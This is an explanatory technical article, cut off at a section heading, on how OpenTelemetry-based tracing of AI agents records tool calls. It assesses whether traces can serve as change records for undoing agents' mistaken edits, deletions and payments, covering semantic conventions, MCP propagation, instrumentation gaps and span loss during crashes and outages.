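# AI agent tracing standards and observability platforms as change records

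## What a trace is and what undoing an action requires

AI agent tracing means recording, step by step, what a software agent built on a language model does. Developers adopted it to find errors, slow steps and high costs. The main shared format and vocabulary come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Commercial platforms receive, store and display the records.

People also use these records to reverse agents' mistakes. Agents now edit files, change database entries, send messages and issue payments, and some of these actions turn out to be wrong. To reverse one, a person needs to know what the agent changed and what was there before. A trace is often the most detailed record available, but its designers had debugging in mind, so a trace that helps someone find a fault may still lack the information needed to restore a deleted file.

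### How an agent works

An agent runs as a loop. The software around the model sends it the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation such as editing a file or calling an API (the interface through which one program uses another). The model cannot run the operation itself, so the software runs it, adds the result to the input and queries the model again. The process repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for the company's coding agent.

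Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change the delivery address on an order. The first model call produces a request to look up the order, and the software returns the details. The second produces a request to update the address, which the software passes to the shop's order system. The third produces a short confirmation message. If the address is wrong, it must be corrected in the order system, outside the conversation. OpenAI similarly notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, and that the closing message signals the end of the turn.

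### From the loop to a tree of spans

Tracing turns the steps of the loop into spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call or tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines a span as having a name, a start and end time, a status, its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. A span also has attributes, which are named values such as the name of the tool, and usually the identifier of a parent span. The parent identifiers link the spans into a tree. The root span has no parent and covers the whole run.

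Redpanda's *How Observability Works*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, gives a small example of a trace. The root span lasts 6.65 seconds. It contains a 4.1-second model call, a 0.4-second run of a tool named get_quote, and a second model call of 2.1 seconds. An engineer can see from these durations that the model calls account for nearly all of the wait.

Redpanda also shows the tool span. Besides the identifiers, times and status, it has three attributes: the operation type, tool name and conversation identifier. The sample omits the arguments passed to the tool and the quote it returned, although Redpanda's available attributes include one for arguments. The omission matters little for a tool that only reads a value. A similar span for the address update would show that an update ran and how long it took, but not the order or the address.

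OpenTelemetry defines a trace implicitly, by its spans, rather than as a separate object, so a trace contains no count of the spans it should have. A missing parent span can be detected because its children still point to it, but when a tool call at the end of a branch is missing, the rest of the tree looks complete.

A span passes through several programs before anyone can look at it. In the case of the address update, instrumentation (the code that creates spans) opens a span when the tool call starts, attaches the attributes and closes the span when the tool returns. An exporter inside the agent's process then sends the finished span over the network. It can send the span straight to storage, but Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Architecture* says most production deployments first process spans in the Collector, a separate OpenTelemetry program. DZone's *Getting Started With OpenTelemetry* lists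 the Collector's parts: receivers take data in, processors filter or reshape it, for instance by removing private information, and exporters send it on. The span finally reaches the platform, where people can search for it. The transfer protocol, defined in OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, covers reliable delivery only between one sender and one receiver, so it alone does not ensure that a span arrives when it has to pass through several programs.

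### Why tracing tolerates missing data

Tracing of this kind grew out of large web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google's engineers used to follow a request from machine to machine. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each run by a different team, so an engineer who noticed that searches were slow could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper attached an identifier to each traced request, passed it from service to service, and collected timed spans in the same tree form that OpenTelemetry uses now.

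In a test on a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average latency by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 1,024, the average rate in Dapper's first production version, produced no measurable slowdown. Sigelman and colleagues found this rate sufficient for busy services, because a pattern that matters in such a service will appear thousands of times. If a fault affects 10,000 requests, a sample of one in 1,024 will catch about ten of them, and the chance of catching none is below one in 10,000. For privacy, Dapper stored only the names of the operations that services called, without their contents, unless a developer chose to add more.

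This reasoning does not apply to a single event. An agent deletes a particular customer's file only once, and at Dapper's sampling rate the chance that a trace of the deletion exists is about 0.1%. *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), a report from the AI security and governance company Kovrr, raises the same objection about records of who authorised an action. Agent tracing need not discard so many traces. Sigelman and colleagues thought that services with little traffic could trace every request with acceptable overhead.

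Sampling rates have changed, but tracing still puts the running application ahead of a complete record. OpenTelemetry's error-handling guidance assumes that users would rather lose telemetry than have the tracing library significantly change how their application behaves. An exporter that cannot reach its destination should therefore not throw an error into the running program. This is sensible for a web shop, where a monitoring fault should not stop sales, but it means that an agent can keep changing records while the account of those changes is lost.

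### What a record must contain to support reversal

Reversing a change means putting the affected thing back as it stood. Whoever does this needs the record to show the following about each action:

- That it happened. A folder disappears from a shared drive. Before anyone goes through the agent's work to repair it, the record has to show that the agent deleted the folder and not a colleague.
- Its exact target and parameters. A calendar holds three meetings called "Budget review", and an entry reading "meeting moved" does not identify which one moved, or to what time. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the case of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data. They call such an action covered but not recoverable.
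- Its order among other actions. An agent renames "report" to "old report" and then saves a new file as "report". The undo has to run backwards, moving the new file out of the way before the old one gets its name back. Numbered events do not always settle the order. In Claude Cowork, an agent product, the numbering starts again when an interrupted session resumes, and Anthropic tells administrators to sort by timestamp and use the numbers only for ties.
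- Its outcome, meaning what the call changed in the world. A payment request times out. The money may or may not have left the account, and refunding a payment that never went through creates a second error.
- The prior state. An agent replaces a customer's phone number. The record gives the customer, the new number and the time, and still nobody can restore the old number from it.

The record as a whole also has to be:

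- Complete. An agent changes 40 prices and the record holds 38 of them. Whoever restores the 38 has no reason to look for the other two. OpenTelemetry (2026) warned in November that a dashboard looks equally empty whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting.
- Unaltered. If someone has edited the old price in the record, the repair puts a false price into the shop. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels. At the lowest there is none. An append-only record prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained record links the entries by computed codes, so that a later edit to one breaks the links after it. A signed record lets an outsider check it without relying on the system that produced it.
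- Still available. An accountant finds in April an error that an agent made in January, and the platform deleted the record in February. Dapper's users wanted traces for at least two weeks, which is a reasonable period for investigating a slow service.

A record that meets all of these requirements is a change record. The prior state is usually the hardest part to supply afterward. Some operations can be reversed without it, as when an agent adds five to a stock count and subtracting five undoes the change. But undoing an overwrite or deletion requires a copy of the old value made before the change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state in agents, similarly concludes that if a system did not save the origin of stored agent data and the means of recovery at the time, an auditor can inspect only the current value, and both audit and rollback fail.

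Some actions cannot be undone even with a change record. Once a recipient has read an email, for example, the sender can at best send a correction.

### Traces and audit logs

An audit log is a record that an organisation keeps as evidence, sometimes because the law requires it. *Data Formats*, documentation from the cloud provider STACKIT, describes audit logs as a "complete and verifiable history" of activity. A trace may cover the same event as an audit log, but an operator can lose some traces and still find most faults. The operator of an audit log is supposed to lose no entries, prevent changes to them and keep them for a set time.

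Some platform makers present traces as an audit trail. Dynatrace's *Getting started with AI agent observability* recommends that companies in regulated industries track every input, reasoning step and output "for a complete audit trail". Microsoft argues in its security guidance that investigators can reconstruct an incident from end to end if teams capture prompts, responses, tool arguments and the permissions in effect. There is a good case for this view, because network monitoring shows only encrypted traffic to a model provider, and security software on a laptop shows only that some program opened a command line. Kovrr argues that the tool call is visible only in the agent's own telemetry. In its test of five coding agents, four recorded both the command they ran and its output.

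Other companies keep traces and audit records separate. Redpanda calls its agent traces transcripts and recommends them for questions about model turns, tool calls, timing and errors. It directs users to a separate audit log for questions of access and accountability. That log lists the accountable user, the affected resource and the policies used to decide the request. Similarly, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* recommends OpenTelemetry for security monitoring, incident investigation and cost analysis, but applies the phrase "one audit trail" to the Compliance API, a separate service that ties every session to an individual user. Customers can use both OpenTelemetry and the Compliance API.

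Audit logging in OpenTelemetry remains unfinished. In *Project Proposal*, GitHub contributor mlenkeit (2024) asked for a working group on the subject and named two technical obstacles. OpenTelemetry's libraries do not report to an application whether its data arrived, and Collectors may lose audit logs in transit. Under the proposed design, an application could wait for confirmation and, if none came, try again or roll back its database transaction. Replying in the proposal's discussion thread in October 2025, the project's Governance Committee declined to form the group. It agreed that the topic was in scope but wanted to finish existing commitments first.

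Whether a trace counts as an audit trail depends partly on whether it is protected against alteration, and few agent systems have such protection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. Nian and colleagues found such protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed. In their runtime test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while model calls last several seconds, so delay does not seem to be the obstacle.

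Even a well-protected audit log can fall short of a change record. The outcome in Redpanda's audit log shows whether the platform allowed, masked or denied an operation, not what the operation changed. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for auditing an agent, covering the action, its context, compliance with policy, responsibility and the integrity of the evidence. None of them requires a record of the prior state. They use "recoverability" to mean that an auditor can reconstruct the action, which may not be enough to undo it.

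*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that comes closer. One controlling agent accepts or rejects every proposed change to a shared state and records each decision as exactly one entry in a log that never loses entries. The entry for an accepted change includes the new state, so the prior state is in the entry for the previous accepted change. The design requires all changes to pass through the controller, which is not the case for an agent with a command line, a browser and accounts on several outside services.

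## What the OpenTelemetry conventions record about an agent's action

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions define common names and meanings for spans and attributes, so that developers can label the same action in the same way. Without them, one developer tracing an address update might store the tool's name under `tool` and another under `function_name`, and a search for the first label would miss every record with the second. The conventions for generative AI (GenAI) cover model calls, agents and tools. Developers can add their own attributes, but other people's software will not be able to interpret them.

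### Spans for agents and workflows

By April 2026 the conventions had spans for creating an agent, running one, running a workflow and executing a tool. A trace of the address update could have this shape:

```
invoke_agent shop-assistant
    chat example-model
    execute_tool get_order
    chat example-model
    execute_tool update_address
    chat example-model
```

The first word on each line is the operation. Instrumentation also stores it in an attribute, `gen_ai.operation.name`, so people can search for every `execute_tool` span.

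An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the requested model and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). It defines the span separately for agents on a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents, and agents inside the application's own process. An application can create a span for each tool call when it runs the agent itself. With a remote agent, it only sends a request and receives an answer, so the trace shows the agent's tool calls only if the service supplies spans for them.

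A `create_agent` span records an agent's creation, usually on a remote service. If the application provides the agent's version, the span can help someone find other runs of the same faulty agent, but it does not help restore an address.

An `invoke_workflow` span covers a process that combines several agents. Whether a trace has one depends on the framework, the library used to build the agents. The CrewAI framework groups agents into a "crew", and under the OpenTelemetry conventions its instrumentation should report a workflow span for each crew. In the ADK framework, the agents that direct other agents already report `invoke_agent` spans, so its instrumentation should not add a workflow span. Anyone looking for a run's top-level span therefore has to search for both names.

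The April list of operations has no entry for planning. If an agent writes a plan before it acts, the plan is part of the output of an ordinary model call, and the trace contains its text only if the developer turned on content capture. This matters little for undoing the agent's work, because the person undoing it needs to know what the agent did, which may differ from what it planned.

### The execute_tool span

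Tools make the changes, so `execute_tool` is the most important span for reversing them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight attributes for it, each with a requirement level. Instrumentation must always set a Required attribute and must set a Conditionally Required one when its stated condition holds. It should set a Recommended attribute by default and leave out an Opt-In one unless the user turns it on.

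Here is the span for the address update, with invented values:

| Attribute | Requirement level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | Conditionally Required, if the operation ended in an error | Absent, because the call succeeded |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `update_address` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended, if available | `call_7Qd2` |
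| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended, if available | "Changes the delivery address on an order" |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended, if available | `function` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In | `{"order_id": "48213", "address": "14 Mill Lane"}` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-In | `{"status": "updated"}` |

It also has the usual span fields, including the name `execute_tool update_address`.

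The conventions require only the operation name, so a span could meet the minimum by showing only that some tool ran between two points in time. The span will usually include the tool's name too, because OpenTelemetry recommends it both as an attribute and as part of the span's name. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the conventions, lists a change in version 1.41 that makes the tool name necessary for naming the span.

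With the default settings, the span would omit the order number and new address because they are in the arguments. OpenTelemetry leaves arguments out by default mainly because they may be sensitive.

The call identifier links the span to the model's request. If the model requests two address updates at once, each request has its own identifier, which also appears on the matching `execute_tool` span. The identifier is part of the exchange between the model and the agent's software, so the shop's order system has no record of `call_7Qd2` unless the developer passes it along. Without that record, nobody can use the identifier to look up the change in the order system.

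The tool span also has no standard attribute for the agent or the conversation. These are recorded on the `invoke_agent` span above it, so if that span is missing, the tool span does not show which agent made the change. OpenTelemetry allows application developers to add the conversation identifier to their other spans, as Redpanda does.

Requirement levels can change between versions. *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a digest from the monitoring company Datadog, reports that in June OpenTelemetry lowered an attribute from Recommended to Opt-In on two web traffic measurements. The attribute records the address of the other machine in a connection, and anyone who relied on it could find it missing after an upgrade unless they turned it on themselves. A similar change to a tool attribute would leave spans that look normal but contain less information.

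### Tool calls through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The shop could connect its order system to an MCP server, a program that offers `update_address` to any agent allowed to connect. An MCP client in the agent's software would send the request, and the server would carry it out.

OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP traffic, which Greptime dates to version 1.39. OpenTelemetry says GenAI instrumentation should create tool spans unless other instrumentation reliably covers every type of tool involved, and it notes that MCP instrumentation may trace MCP calls as well. One address update can therefore leave an `execute_tool` span, an MCP span or both. Someone counting spans to find out how many orders the agent changed may count the same order twice. If an action added five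 to a stock count and left both spans, undoing it once per span would subtract ten.

The MCP server is a separate program from the agent, and another company may run it. Its spans join the agent's trace only if the client passes on the trace's identifier. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports that the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 standardizes how to do this. The client puts the tracing information in the request's metadata under fixed names. One of them, `traceparent`, holds the identifiers of the trace and the calling span. The server can then attach its own spans beneath the calling span, and the systems it calls can do the same. Several MCP libraries already did this informally, but other traces from before the specification may stop at the client.

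Spans from these later systems can be more useful for reversing an action than the agent's own. The `execute_tool` span records what the agent requested. A span from the order system's database may show which database received the write, or even the query, but it would not normally include the address that the write replaced.

According to AAIF, the same specification deprecates MCP's built-in logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records. MCP servers will therefore depend more on tracing, including to record what their tools did.

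### The standard fields compared with what a reversal needs

The table compares the April 2026 definitions with the requirements for reversing an action. It also includes several facts a person would want before they start to undo it, such as whether the action changed anything.

| What the person needs to know | Standard field on the tool span | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| That the action happened | Operation name, tool name, times | Shows that the tool ran, not that anything changed |
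| The changed resource | None | The arguments may identify it |
| The parameters | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In |
| The order of actions | Start and end times | Parallel calls can overlap |
| The outcome | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `error.type`, status | Shows what the tool reported; the result is Opt-In |
| The prior state | None | An earlier read may have captured it by chance |
| Whether the action wrote or only read | None | The tool's name may suggest it |
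| Whether anyone can reverse it | None | Depends on knowledge of the tool |
| Whether a person approved it | None | The chat history may show it |
| Who authorised it | None | The conversation identifier, on the parent span, may lead to a user |

The conventions define names for facts but do not control how they are stored. Whether the record is complete, unaltered and still available depends on the software that transmits and stores the spans.

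In the address update, the **changed resource** is order 48213. If the developer captured the arguments, the span contains that number under whatever name the tool's author chose, such as `order_id`, `id` or `ref`. A person can work this out by reading one span, but a program that lists everything an agent touched needs a separate rule for each tool. Some arguments don't identify the resource. For example, a tool that cancels a customer's latest order may take only the customer's number, and by the time someone investigates, the latest order may be a different one.

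The conventions are more precise about what an agent reads than about what it changes. A `retrieval` span, which covers a search in a document store or similar system, has an attribute for the data source and an Opt-In attribute for the documents found, each with an identifier and a relevance score. The conventions have no matching attribute for documents that an agent writes or deletes.

The attribute `gen_ai.tool.type` mainly describes how and where a tool runs, not whether it changes things or only looks them up. For a "function", the agent supplies the parameters and the client application runs the code. An "extension" calls outside services from the agent's side. A "datastore" tool gives access to external data, and OpenTelemetry's definition covers both retrieval and "knowledge updates", so a tool with this value may read or change data.

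A tool's name often shows whether a call reads or changes data, as `update_address` does. But a coding agent may do most of its work through one tool that runs commands, in which case the span for listing a folder has the same tool name as the span for erasing it. If such an agent makes 300 calls in a run, a reviewer cannot filter out the harmless ones without the arguments.

Calls that run one after another are easy to sort by time. Parallel calls are harder because spans show when each call began and ended in the agent's software, not when the receiving system applied the change. If an agent sends two address updates for the same customer order at once, the call that started first may take effect last, so the trace does not show which address the order ended up with.

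Retries can cause a similar problem. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the span for a model call should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, so that the recorded time matches the real wait. Repeating a model call changes nothing outside the conversation. But if a developer wraps a payment tool in the same way, a single span could cover two attempts that both took money.

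The result attribute is for what the tool returned after a successful call. If the call fails, the record may contain only an error type, such as `timeout`, which does not show whether the tool made the change before the call failed.

**Prior state.** The trace of the address update may happen to contain the old address, because the agent looked up the order a few seconds before changing it. With content capture on, the result of `get_order` would include the address at that time. Another agent might overwrite the address without looking up the order, or use a tool that returns only the order's status. A customer could also change the address between the agent's read and its write. The conventions have no attribute that marks a value as the one a call replaced, so even when the old address is in the trace, someone has to find it and judge whether it was still current.

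An `execute_tool` span has the same fields whether the tool sends an email or saves a draft. Only someone who knows the tools can tell that sending the email can't be undone.

Approval is just as hard to find. If an agent asks in the chat whether it should go ahead and the user agrees, the exchange is in the message history, which the conventions mark as Opt-In. If the user clicks an "Allow" button instead, the chat may not show the approval. The agent and tool spans also have no standard attribute for the person behind a request. The conversation identifier may lead to a user account if the application kept its own list of which user held each conversation.

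Automated checks on instrumentation do not close these gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write instrumentation for other frameworks. The Weaver tool checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. This should make spans more consistent across frameworks. But a tool span without arguments or a result still follows the conventions, so it can pass the check and be of little help in undoing the action.

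### Versions and current status

An OpenTelemetry working group started on the GenAI conventions in 2024. In version 1.27.0, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* covered requests to models and related measurements. The project labeled them Experimental and encouraged people to use them only in "limited non-critical workloads". OpenTelemetry added conventions for Microsoft's Azure AI Inference service in October 2024 and for embeddings (numerical representations of text) in November. In 2025, OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* described a fragmented field in which some agent frameworks had built-in instrumentation and others relied on outside tools. The new conventions were meant to have all of them report in the same way.

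Greptime lists many changes to the conventions since then. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also restructured the chat history. Instrumentation had been recording each message as a separate event, which produced many small events in long conversations and made them hard to search. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls and tool definitions. Version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, and version 1.40 added the `retrieval` span. Version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow` and split `invoke_agent` into remote and in-process forms.

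In the earlier of two April 2026 texts, OpenTelemetry recommended that the span for a remote agent include the response identifier and the model that responded. The later text no longer lists either for that span. The model that responds can differ from the one requested, so someone investigating a bad run of a remote agent may no longer be able to tell which model it used.

In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved the GenAI, OpenAI and MCP definitions to their own repository. Datadog explains that the working group can now make changes without waiting for the general release cycle. The old definitions remain as deprecated stubs that point to the new location. A short notice titled *Moved* has replaced the old overview page.

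The front page of OpenTelemetry's new repository showed no published releases in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that there was still no official release on 21 August. On 4 December Holloran wrote that everything in the repository still had the status Development, which means attribute names can change. Of the eight attributes on the April `execute_tool` span, only `error.type` was Stable, and it comes from OpenTelemetry's general conventions.

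### Reading a year-old trace

Suppose that in December 2026 a shop discovers its agent has been entering wrong addresses for a year. Someone has to search the old traces for every affected order. The changing names cause several problems.

The date of a trace does not show which names it uses. Under OpenTelemetry's transition rule, existing instrumentation on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names by default. It should switch to the new names only if the operator sets the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` option. Two of the shop's services could therefore have used different names on the same day, and a single service's names could have changed from one day to the next because an engineer edited a setting.

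A search under one name can then miss traces without any sign that they exist. For example, an investigator looking for runs that used a certain model provider who searches only `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss every trace that uses `gen_ai.system` instead.

Missing attributes are also harder to interpret in old traces. If a tool span has no `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, content capture may have been off, or the instrumentation may predate the attribute. In the second case, the arguments may still be in the trace under another name, so it is worth looking for them before concluding that content capture was off.

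The same attribute name can have different meanings, as in Holloran's example of the input token count. The convention includes tokens the provider had cached from earlier requests. OpenAI's own count includes them and Anthropic's leaves them out, so instrumentation that copies each provider's number records two different quantities under one name. This affects cost reports more than reversal, but it shows that a familiar attribute name doesn't prove the instrumentation followed the definition. The name for tokens written to the cache has also changed, from `cache_creation` in OpenTelemetry in April to `cache_write` in Holloran's December guide.

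OpenTelemetry has a way to handle renaming. Telemetry can include a schema URL, which identifies the version of the conventions in use, so that software can translate old names into new ones. But in June the front page of the GenAI repository had only "TODO" under the heading for its schema URL. Other parts are further along. Datadog reported in May that the Collector had gained functions for converting GenAI telemetry to a common form, and that the project had accepted a new schema format. By June the Collector had experimental support for that format.

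Translation can fix a renamed attribute, but it cannot supply an argument that the old instrumentation never recorded. It also works only if someone knows which names the old instrumentation used. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their instrumentation so that it changes only when they decide to upgrade. Anyone who may need old traces to undo changes would also benefit from noting the date of each upgrade and keeping a copy of the definitions that applied before it, particularly since the old pages now lead to stubs.

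## Actions that never reach the trace store

An agent's action can be missing from the platform by accident. In some cases, no instrumentation covered the action, so no span existed. In others, the instrumentation created a span, but it was lost on the way to storage because of a crash, a full queue or an outage. Operators also drop spans on purpose, through sampling and filtering, but they can look up the rules they set.

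### Where instrumentation can record an action

Adding OpenTelemetry to an application records nothing without instrumentation (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Developers can place instrumentation at several points, but each point misses some actions.

The agent framework is often the most convenient place to add tracing. Many frameworks offer hooks, which let outside code run before and after each step. Chatwoot's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation* describes hooks in one agent library that produce spans for model calls, tool runs and the agent as a whole, and an event whenever one agent hands over to another. But a hook works only when the framework runs the step. If the shop's developers write a function that tidies up orders after each conversation and calls the order system directly, the framework's hooks do not cover it.

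Support also varies by framework. Weave, the Weights & Biases product that displays agent traces, automatically instruments a list of agent libraries, but developers of custom agents have to add the instrumentation themselves. OpenSearch can find and turn on installed instrumentation for model providers, but this setting is off by default.

Developers can also add spans by hand. In OpenSearch's library, they put a line beginning `@observe` above a function, and the library creates a span each time the function runs. This works for any tool, but a developer has to remember to add the line. If someone adds a `cancel_order` tool without it, the agent can cancel orders for months while its traces show only the other tools.

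A gateway is a program that forwards requests from an agent to the services it uses. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* (2026) compares two versions of a finance assistant, one on Amazon's managed agent service and one that combines the LangChain framework with Envoy AI Gateway. A gateway placed in front of the tools can record every request that passes through it, even from an agent with no instrumentation, but not commands the agent runs on its own machine or connections that bypass the gateway.

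The model provider can supply traces too. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta of trace export in October. It covers the Messages API, Claude Managed Agents and the Claude SDKs, and sends traces to the customer's existing tools. When the shop's software runs `update_address`, Anthropic's servers handle the model's tool request and the result that the shop's software returns. They have no contact with the order system, so a span from those servers cannot confirm that the address changed.

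eBPF lets small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which other programs use to open files and reach the network. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends instrumentation that needs no code changes for third-party software that developers cannot edit, and lists eBPF among the advanced options. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation in 2026. An eBPF tracer covers only the machines it runs on and the kinds of event its developers chose to record. Because it works below the level of the agent, it can link a deletion to a process but not to a particular tool call.

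Suppose a coding agent uses its command tool to run a script named `cleanup.py`. The script deletes 200 local files and then sends a request to a cloud storage service to delete a backup.

| Recording point | What it could record |
|---|---|
| Framework hook | One tool call, lasting as long as the script |
| Hand-written span on the command tool | The same single call |
| Gateway | The request to the storage service, if the script sends it through the gateway |
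| Model provider's export | The model's request to run the script, and the output that the agent's software returned |
| eBPF | The start of the script, the file deletions and the network connection, if the tracer covers those events |

The usual trace of a coding agent would show one successful command, but not the files it deleted. Getting that list would require the eBPF record, or a script that prints each file's name when deleting it.

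### How trace identifiers pass between programs

Recording an action at several points helps only if the spans can be joined. Within one program, the OpenTelemetry library stores the current span in an object called the context, and a new span takes its parent from there. If the context is empty, the library starts a new trace. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* requires the library to generate the new trace's identifier at random by default.

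Between programs, the caller has to send the identifiers along, as MCP clients do with `traceparent`. Here is such a string, with invented values:

```
00-7d1f0c52e9ab4e36b8c4a1905f3e6d27-a41e93b07c5d2f68-01
```

The string starts with the format version. The long number identifies the trace, and the shorter one identifies the calling span. The final two digits hold flags, including one that shows whether the caller is keeping this trace.

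How the string travels depends on what the agent calls:

- For a remote tool that the agent calls without MCP, the client puts it in a header of the web request.
- A subprocess, meaning a program that the agent starts on the same machine, receives no web request. The agent's software can place the string in an environment variable, a named value that the new program inherits. OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilize this method in 2026. Many command-line programs contain no tracing code and ignore the variable.
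- A sub-agent inside the same program can inherit the context directly, but the link may break if the main agent puts the task in a queue and another worker picks it up later. Honeycomb, an observability company, notes that when a prompt inside a tool starts an agent, the sub-agent's internal operations are harder to reach.

The link can also break when services use different tracing products. DZone describes an investigation in which trace context does not pass between two services for this reason. The engineer falls back on timestamps, then loses eight minutes working out whether a mismatch between them comes from a time zone or from the real order of events.

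A broken link is harder to notice than a missing span. Suppose the shop's main agent delegates to a sub-agent, which issues twelve refunds under a new trace identifier. The main agent's trace shows a 40-second call to `delegate_refunds` with nothing beneath it. The sub-agent's top span has no parent identifier, so its trace looks like an independent run and there is no sign that a record is missing. Someone who opens the main trace to undo what was done in the conversation may think there is one action to examine, when there are twelve refunds.

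An investigator can try to rejoin the two traces by time, machine and order number. This works when the shop is quiet, but if three customers asked for refunds in the same minute, several pairings may fit. Developers can reduce the risk by passing the conversation identifier to the sub-agent as an ordinary parameter and storing it on each span, so that the connection does not depend on `traceparent` alone.

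### Agents that write instrumentation

Much of the coverage is missing because instrumenting each framework takes engineers' labour. An engineer has to find suitable places to attach code, match the framework's operations to the semantic conventions, test the result and repeat the work when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is trialling AI agents that write instrumentation to see whether they can take over much of this work, including drafting the plan that engineers review.

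Weaver checks telemetry that the instrumentation has already produced. In Arize AI's instructions for checking its own instrumentation, most of the violations Weaver reports are missing attributes, and the improvements it suggests are warnings about names that are not yet stable. The developer extends the code, adds a test and reruns the check until the list of missing attributes shrinks, which adds attributes to existing spans. But if the new instrumentation overlooks the function a framework uses to delete stored files, there is no span for that deletion for Weaver to check, and the telemetry can pass.

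A reviewer who knows the framework might notice the omission in the plan. A more direct test is to have an agent perform a scripted set of actions, such as ten reads, five writes and two deletions, and then count the spans. The script could also include a failed call and a sub-agent.

### A crash during an action

A span created inside the agent's program must still be exported before it can be stored. OpenTelemetry's library has two built-in processors that send spans to an exporter. The simple processor sends each span as soon as it finishes, and the batch processor sends finished spans in groups. Neither exports a span that is still open.

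Suppose a tool needs 40 seconds to delete a large folder, and the agent's process crashes after 30. Part of the folder is gone. The span for the deletion and the `invoke_agent` span above it were both still open, so both are lost with the process. The platform may have spans for earlier steps that had finished, but it will never receive their parent span.

Finished spans that point to a missing parent suggest that the run ended abruptly. The model call just before the deletion had also finished, so if the developer turned on content capture, the call's recorded output contains the request to delete the folder. An investigator can learn from that request what the agent was about to do, but not how far it got.

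Spans that finished shortly before the crash can also be lost if they were still waiting in a batch, where they stay for up to five seconds by default. An orderly shutdown exports the queued spans if it finishes within its time limit, but a process that the operating system kills can't export them. Some cloud services suspend a program as soon as it has answered a request. For these cases, OpenTelemetry provides `ForceFlush`, which tries to export all the spans finished so far.

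Developers could call `ForceFlush` after every deletion or payment to export the span sooner, although OpenTelemetry advises using it only where absolutely necessary. This would not help if the process crashed during the action. To cover that case, developers could use a custom processor to record the action when its span starts, or write a separate record before the action runs.

### The batch queue during an outage

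With its documented default settings, the batch processor in the agent's program queues up to 2,048 spans and drops new ones when the queue is full. It sends a batch after 5,000 milliseconds or when 512 spans are waiting, whichever comes first, and cancels an export that takes longer than 30,000 milliseconds. OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, the C++ reference page, gives the same defaults for queue size, batch size and delay.

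Platforms sometimes become unavailable. Sentry's *Ingestion delays across all data* (2026) reports an incident on 4 November that slowed intake of all data types, including spans, in its US region. Honeycomb's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an intake outage on 25 November. Someone searching at the time may not be able to tell a delay from an outage, but delayed spans arrive later.

Consider a platform that accepts nothing for one minute, under these assumptions:

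- One program runs many agents and produces a steady 100 spans per second. In Redpanda's sample trace, a run produced four spans in 6.65 seconds, so this is roughly 170 such runs at once.
- The program sends spans straight to the platform, with the default settings and no Collector.
- The queue is empty when the outage begins.
- The exporter keeps retrying a batch until the 30-second limit and then discards it. Once the platform returns, delivery is almost immediate.

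| Seconds into the outage | What happens to new spans | Spans lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 500 spans leave as a batch, which the exporter discards at second 35 | 500 |
| 5 to 25.5 | 2,048 spans fill the queue | 0 |
| 25.5 to 35 | The queue is full | 952 |
| 35 to 40.1 | A second batch leaves, making room for 512 spans | 0 |
| 40.1 to 60 | The queue is full again | 1,988 |

The program loses 3,440 of its 6,000 spans, or 57%. The platform later shows activity from two parts of the minute, with gaps before, between and after them. Many traces will be missing some of their spans.

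At two spans per second, the queue never comes close to filling, but the first batch of ten spans still reaches its 30-second limit and is lost. A larger queue would not prevent this. The other 110 spans are kept, so the loss is only 8%. But if one of the ten lost spans recorded a deletion, the only record of that deletion is gone.

### Telemetry errors and the running application

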